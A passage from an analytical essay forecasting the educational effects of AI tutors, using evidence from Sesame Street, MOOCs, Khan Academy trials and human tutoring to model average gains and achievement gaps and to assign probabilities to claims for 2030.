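The evaluators concluded that television could reduce the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged children, and the press reported this as good news. Buckingham describes in *Measuring and debating effectiveness* how other researchers soon challenged the conclusion. In 1975, Cook and colleagues reanalysed the data and asked whether the programme was actually widening the gap, since better-off children watched more of it and learned at least as much. The reanalysis also raised a dilemma that applies equally to AI tutors, about whether to welcome a programme that teaches every child something but leaves poor children further behind.

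Kearney and Levine studied the effect of *Sesame Street* on a whole generation. In 1969, about a third of Americans lived where they couldn't receive the programme, often because the local station used a signal that had a shorter range and that many sets couldn't pick up. The researchers compared children young enough to have watched with slightly older ones, in places with good and bad reception. Children with better reception were 14% more likely to be in the right school grade for their age. The effect was especially strong for boys, for Black children and in disadvantaged areas, and this is the evidence that the programme narrowed a gap. The researchers could not establish any effect on the children's eventual level of education or on their working lives. The summary of the published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), lists only boys as benefiting more, so the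 narrowing is less certain than the overall benefit. Mares and Pan (2013) reviewed studies from 15 countries and found that children learned from the programme in poorer and richer countries alike.

*Sesame Street* is evidence against the strong form of Meyer's claim, because it taught millions of children without a teacher. But it had two advantages that an AI tutor in a school lacks. Small children watched it for fun, so engagement was not a problem. Fewer than one in five four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970, so it also had little competition. The closest parallel today would be a tutor for students who have no other help and enjoy using it. Remedial mathematics in a school that already has teachers and practice software is a much harder case.

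### How the choice of comparison changes the forecast

The table shows what each reference class would predict for the average student offered an AI tutor, and the main reason that prediction could mislead. The table omits MOOCs because few studies compared MOOC students with similar people who had not taken the course.

| Reference class | Typical effect | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Practice software with optional use | About 0.01 SD | Ignores gains among light users |
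| Practice software in mathematics experiments | 0.05–0.20 SD | The software could not hold a conversation |
| Human tutoring, 1,000 students or more | 0.16 SD | Students may find a person harder to ignore |
| *Sesame Street* experiment | 0.36 SD | Preschool children with few alternatives |
| Human tutoring, all trials | 0.42 SD | Mostly small programmes, many in early reading |
| Bloom's students' experiments | 2.0 SD | Narrow test, extra quizzes |

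Before any evidence about AI is considered, a forecast based on Bloom is more than a hundred times as large as one based on optional software. Most of that difference disappears when both forecasts draw on large programmes and broad tests. Human tutoring at scale, at 0.16 SD, then falls within the range for ordinary practice software. The forecast for a school district therefore depends surprisingly little on whether an AI tutor is more like a person or a program. A reasonable starting estimate is 0.05 to 0.20 SD either way, and the Tennessee result of 0.062 SD a year is near the bottom of that range.

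Making sure that students use the tutor makes a much bigger difference. With supervised time, the forecast is the gain of 0.05 to 0.20 SD just given, and perhaps more where existing teaching is weak. In India, by Khan's figure, students gained about 0.45 SD from roughly 21 extra hours of practice, a gain per hour nearly three times that in Tennessee. If students are free to ignore the tutor, the best guess for the average student is a gain close to zero, as it was for most people who registered for a MOOC.

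The choice of comparison affects the forecast for inequality even more, because the comparisons point in different directions. MOOCs and on-demand tutoring suggest that better-off or higher-achieving students will take more advantage of an optional tool. *Sesame Street* suggests that a free tool can help disadvantaged children most, even when richer children use it more, provided that the disadvantaged children use it and have few alternatives.

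## Claims about AI tutors tested against the numbers

How much a tool raises average scores depends on how many students use it, for how long, and how much each hour adds to their learning:

average gain = share of students who take part × hours each × net gain per hour

This gives the effect of assignment. Leaving out the share gives the effect on participants. The gain per hour is "net" because students always give something up to use the tool. In Tennessee they gave up other remedial lessons, so the gain includes only what they learned beyond what those lessons would have taught them. A net gain can be negative. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a 2008 Indian study in which computer practice helped students when it was added to their lessons but greatly lowered their scores when it replaced lessons.

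### The model applied to Khanmigo

The second year of Oreopoulos and Low's trial supplies all three numbers:

- **Share: 0.61.** This is the average share of the year that assigned students spent in the remedial programme. A student who left after two of the three terms counts as two thirds.
- **Hours: 17.6.** A student who stayed all year practised for about 2.2 hours in the autumn, 7.1 in the winter and 8.3 in the spring.
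- **Net gain per hour: 0.0077 SD.**

Multiplying the participation rate, the hours per participant and the gain per hour gives 0.61 × 17.6 × 0.0077, or 0.08 SD, for all assigned students. For participants alone, 17.6 × 0.0077 is 0.14 SD. Both results match the trial, but the match doesn't test the model, because Oreopoulos and Low calculated the gain per hour from the trial's overall effect. The model is useful for working out what would have to change for a bolder claim to be true.

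At 0.0077 SD per hour, a participant would need about 130 hours to gain 1 SD and about 260 hours to gain 2 SD. At 17.6 hours a year, gaining 2 SD would take about 15 years. Even if schools never shortened or cancelled a session, daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes would total 75 to 120 hours in a 180-day school year, so gaining 2 SD would take at least two years. The rate is uncertain, and at the highest rate in the trial's plausible range, 2 SD would take about 130 hours, while at the lowest it would take thousands.

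### Whether gains rise in proportion to hours

These calculations assume that the hundredth hour adds as much as the first. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary Khan Academy practice. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* found that classes practising for 6.6 hours a year gained 0.031 SD. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice time, to a projected 0.085 SD for classes practising 30 minutes a week.

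Keen students practise more and also learn more for other reasons, which could produce the same pattern. Yamkovenko, in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, describes how researchers, including some from Khan Academy, tried to rule this out. They used the average practice hours of each student's classmates in place of her own, and compared the same teachers and students across years. They also checked whether reading scores rose with mathematics practice, as they might have if teaching had improved in general, and found that they did not.

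The data showed no minimum amount of practice that students needed before they benefited, although Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, had expected one, according to Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026). But the data cover only about 0 to 30 hours a year, far less than 130 or 260 hours. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment in which 45 minutes of practice a week raised scores, but 90 minutes raised them no further. If gains stopped at 30 hours, the most a student could gain in a year at the Tennessee rate would be 0.23 SD.

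Gains from very short experiments also can't be scaled up in proportion to time. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, students gained 0.38 SD from one hour with an AI tutor. At that rate they would gain 2 SD in less than six hours. But the tutors had a list of each student's mistakes on the first test, so they could spend the first hour on the problems that were easiest to fix, and the students took the second test straight afterwards. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that the gain from studying with AI was smaller a week later.

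### What could change each number

The table starts from the Tennessee result and changes one number at a time, then all three.

| Scenario | Share | Hours each | Gain per hour | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, second year | 0.61 | 17.6 | 0.0077 | 0.08 SD |
| Everyone takes part all year | 1.00 | 17.6 | 0.0077 | 0.14 SD |
| Twice the hours | 0.61 | 35.2 | 0.0077 | 0.17 SD |
| Rate of ordinary Khan Academy practice | 0.61 | 17.6 | 0.0047 | 0.05 SD |
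| Rate of the Indian trial | 0.61 | 17.6 | 0.022 | 0.24 SD |
| Full participation, twice the hours, Indian rate | 1.00 | 35.2 | 0.022 | 0.77 SD |

**Share.** In Tennessee the share was below 1 mainly because students left the sessions once they had caught up, so raising it would mean keeping students who no longer need the help. In other places a low share is a failure. For example, K-12 Dive reports that only 61% of students in one district and 53% in the other used the AI reading tutor at all. Anyone who assumes a higher share should have usage records for every student in a school, including those who never log in.

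**Hours.** American classes in Yamkovenko's data averaged 10 to 15 minutes of practice a week, at most half of what Khan Academy recommends. The extra staff in the Indian trial raised practice more than sixfold. But in another Indian programme that Oreopoulos and colleagues describe, use fell to about half the previous year's level when the people running the computer labs were there less. A district that plans for more hours therefore needs to set aside the time and pay someone to supervise the practice.

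Khan Academy's *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us* reports a gain of 0.44 to 0.47 SD, or roughly 0.022 SD for each extra hour of practice. But the software had no AI tutor, and some of the gain may have come from matching the exercises to what teachers were covering. De Barros (2021) found an effect of only 0.01 SD, or less than 0.001 SD per hour, after six months in which students typically used practice software for 20 to 40 minutes a week.

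To show that an AI tutor raises the gain per hour, researchers would have to give students the same exercises with and without it for a year. In the trial at 19 universities, Li and colleagues found higher exam scores but no change in recorded engagement, such as attendance or completed homework, so AI may have helped students learn more from the same amount of study. However, these records missed most of what students did outside class.

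The three numbers also affect one another. Bringing in reluctant students raises the share, but these students will probably practise less and learn less per hour. The 0.77 SD in the last row of the table is therefore very optimistic, but it is still less than half of 2 SD.

### A model of the gap

The same calculation, done separately for two groups, shows what happens to the gap between them:

change in gap = advantaged group's average gain − disadvantaged group's average gain

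A positive result means a wider gap. The three illustrations below use invented numbers. Every student gains 0.008 SD per hour, so a student who does 20 hours gains 0.16 SD.

| Illustration | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access, unequal use | 0.6 × 20 × 0.008 = 0.096 | 0.3 × 10 × 0.008 = 0.024 | +0.07 SD |
| Required use for all | 1.0 × 20 × 0.008 = 0.16 | 1.0 × 20 × 0.008 = 0.16 | 0 |
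| Provision for weaker students only | 0.2 × 20 × 0.008 = 0.032 | 0.4 × 20 × 0.008 = 0.064 | −0.03 SD |

With equal access but unequal use, half as many disadvantaged students take part and each does half as many hours, so their group gains only a quarter as much.

Requiring use leaves the gap unchanged only if both groups gain equally from each hour. If advantaged students gained 0.009 SD per hour and disadvantaged students 0.007, the gap would grow by 0.04 SD even with identical hours. Something like this may happen with Khan Academy, where higher-achieving students benefited most, only partly because they practised more. But Stanford University reports that stronger and weaker students benefited more equally when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of time. Brunskill advises teachers to focus on progress rather than minutes. Schools would then have to give weaker students the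 extra time they need to master the same number of skills.

In the last illustration, the school gives the tutor only to students who are behind, who make up 40% of the disadvantaged group and 20% of the advantaged one. Participants gain 0.16 SD on their classmates, but the gap between the two groups shrinks by just 0.03 SD, because most disadvantaged students don't get the tutor and some advantaged students do. A school that wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor can't rely on remedial teaching alone.

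All three changes are less than a tenth of the gap in PISA science scores, which is about 0.85 SD.

### Five claims and their probabilities

The next table turns the five main claims about AI tutors into forecasts for the end of 2030. "Scheduled" means that schools set aside time for the tutor, and "optional" means that students have free access and decide whether to use it. The average effects cover school trials published from 2027 to 2030 that involve at least 1,000 students and last at least a school year. They measure how being assigned a tutor affects scores on broad tests, and they include the effect of any exercises that come with the tutor, which favours the hopeful claims. Changes in the gap are also measured over a school year.

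The probabilities are rough judgments. The model helps rule out some outcomes but doesn't produce the percentages. The last column shows roughly what probability someone would reach if they accepted the same direct evidence but started from a different reference class.

| Claim | What would make it true | Probability | From another reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains near 2 SD | Scheduled: average effect of at least 1.5 SD | Under 1% | 3% (Bloom's students' experiments) |
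| As good as human tutors | Scheduled: average effect of at least 0.16 SD | 30% | 50% (human tutoring trials of all sizes) |
| Free access narrows gaps | Optional: gap shrinks by at least 0.05 SD | 3% | 15% (*Sesame Street*) |
| AI tutors widen gaps | Optional: gap grows by at least 0.05 SD | 10% | 5% (*Sesame Street*) |
| Failure like that of MOOCs | Optional: average effect below 0.05 SD | 80% | 55% (spread of chatbots) |
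| Failure even with time set aside | Scheduled: average effect below 0.05 SD | 20% | 45% (all large education trials) |

### Gains near two standard deviations

Large human tutoring programmes raise scores by 0.16 SD on average, about a tenth of the 1.5 SD needed here, and the Tennessee programme raised them by 0.062 SD a year. American fifth-graders improve by about 0.40 SD in a school year, so a gain of 2 SD would require five extra years of normal progress in one year. This comparison doesn't depend on whether gains rise in proportion to hours.

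Starting from the experiments by Bloom's students makes little difference, because their gain of two standard deviations was measured on narrow tests and was only partly due to tutoring. AI is improving fast enough that the probability shouldn't be zero, but students would still have the same number of school hours in which to learn, even with a better model.

The evidence supports the smaller claim that where ordinary teaching is weak, a closely supervised programme can raise scores by nearly half an SD in a year, as practice software did in India. If two independent trials in ordinary schools found that an AI tutor raised scores by 0.5 SD or more on a broad test, a gain of 2 SD would still be unlikely, but the gain per hour would clearly be far above the Tennessee rate.

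### Matching human tutors

For short sessions with adults who make an effort, this claim is already close to true. Northcutt and colleagues found AI and human tutors equivalent on average after an hour. Six of their AI tutors also passed the equivalence test individually, though testing each tutor separately makes it more likely that some passed by chance. The cheapest of the six, which used Gemma 4 31B, cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

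Over a school year, tutors also have to get students to come back. LA School Report quotes a brief from a Stanford tutoring research centre arguing that proven programmes depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged". An AI tutor that teaches as well per hour as a human tutor will produce smaller gains if students spend half as long with it.

The forecast therefore uses the results of large human programmes as its standard. It starts from experiments with mathematics practice software, which found effects of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, so 0.16 SD is possible but above the middle of the range. The Tennessee result lowers the probability of reaching 0.16 SD. Two things raise it: the gain of 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone, where students used an AI tutor during ordinary lessons, and the prospect of tutors that start the conversation themselves. The universities' gain of 0.26 SD counts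 for less because the instructors had volunteered to redesign their courses.

Someone who starts from human tutoring trials of all sizes, where the average effect is 0.42 SD, would reasonably put the chance at about one half. This is the largest disagreement over any of the hopeful claims, and a single trial could do much to settle it. Researchers would randomly assign students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or the same exercises without a tutor, give each group equal time in the timetable, and test all the students at the end of the year. If the AI group gained as much as the human-tutored group and clearly more than the exercise group, the probability should rise well above one half.

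### Narrower or wider gaps

Optional use is likely to change the gap only slightly, because few students use optional tools much. If each participant gains 0.14 SD, as in Tennessee, one group's participation rate would have to be 37 percentage points higher than the other's to change the gap by 0.05 SD. In the school system that offered free on-demand tutoring, only 19% of students ever used it. With that overall rate and two groups of equal size, a 37-point difference would mean almost nobody in one group used it.

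Both forecasts about gaps start from the evidence on that service and MOOCs, which suggests that students who need help most are less likely to take it up. Gaps are therefore more likely to widen than to narrow. *Sesame Street* suggests the opposite, and starting from it raises the forecast chance of narrowing to about 15%. But its young viewers needed no persuading to watch and had few alternatives, unlike most students who are offered an AI tutor.

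Better tutors would make unequal use matter more. If participants gained 0.30 SD instead of 0.14, a 17-percentage-point difference in participation would change the gap by 0.05 SD. The sceptics' fear is therefore more plausible if AI tutors teach as well as the optimists expect.

The evidence best supports the view that AI tutors can narrow gaps if schools give supervised time with them to the students who are furthest behind, and will probably widen gaps slightly if use is optional. Large trials that report use and gains by family income would be the best test. If poorer students with optional access used a tutor at least as much as richer students in several school districts, widening would become much less likely. Widening would become more likely if poorer students continued to use tutors half as much as richer students while participants' gains doubled.

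Even if AI tutors did no harm, general chatbots could widen the gap if poorer students used them mainly to avoid work.

### Failing as MOOCs did

About one in twenty MOOC registrations led to a certificate. Khan Academy reports that around 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo. If 15% of students took part and did as many hours as participants in Tennessee, the average gain across all students would be 0.15 × 0.14, or 0.02 SD. About 37% of students would have to choose to take part, for the same number of hours, to raise the average to 0.05 SD.

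That could happen. Nearly half of 15-year-olds in OECD countries already use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and someone who started from that figure would put the chance of failure much lower, at about 55%. But weekly chatbot use doesn't show how many students would choose a tutor that makes them do the work. When use is optional, the sceptics are probably right that most students given a free AI tutor won't use it enough to learn noticeably more.

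Their case is much weaker when schools set aside time. Tennessee's average of 0.062 SD a year is slightly above the 0.05 SD threshold, and experiments with practice software usually find effects above it too. The main reason for doubt is that large education trials often find very small effects. The median is 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000 students, and someone who started from that figure would put the chance of failure at nearly one half. Setting aside time also doesn't guarantee that students will use a tutor, as the AI reading tutor showed.

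The forecasts for scheduled use imply a probability of about 50% that the average effect will be between 0.05 and 0.16 SD, which makes this the most likely outcome. It would disappoint both sides because the effect would be too small to match human tutoring but large enough to be worth $15 per student.

Two sets of results could soon change these forecasts. One is the Tennessee students' scores on the state test, which Khan Academy doesn't use to choose the students' exercises. If the gain disappears on that test, failure becomes more likely even when time is scheduled. The other is how much students use the redesigned Khanmigo. If more than a third of students with optional access practise with it for half an hour a week all year, the 80% forecast is too high.
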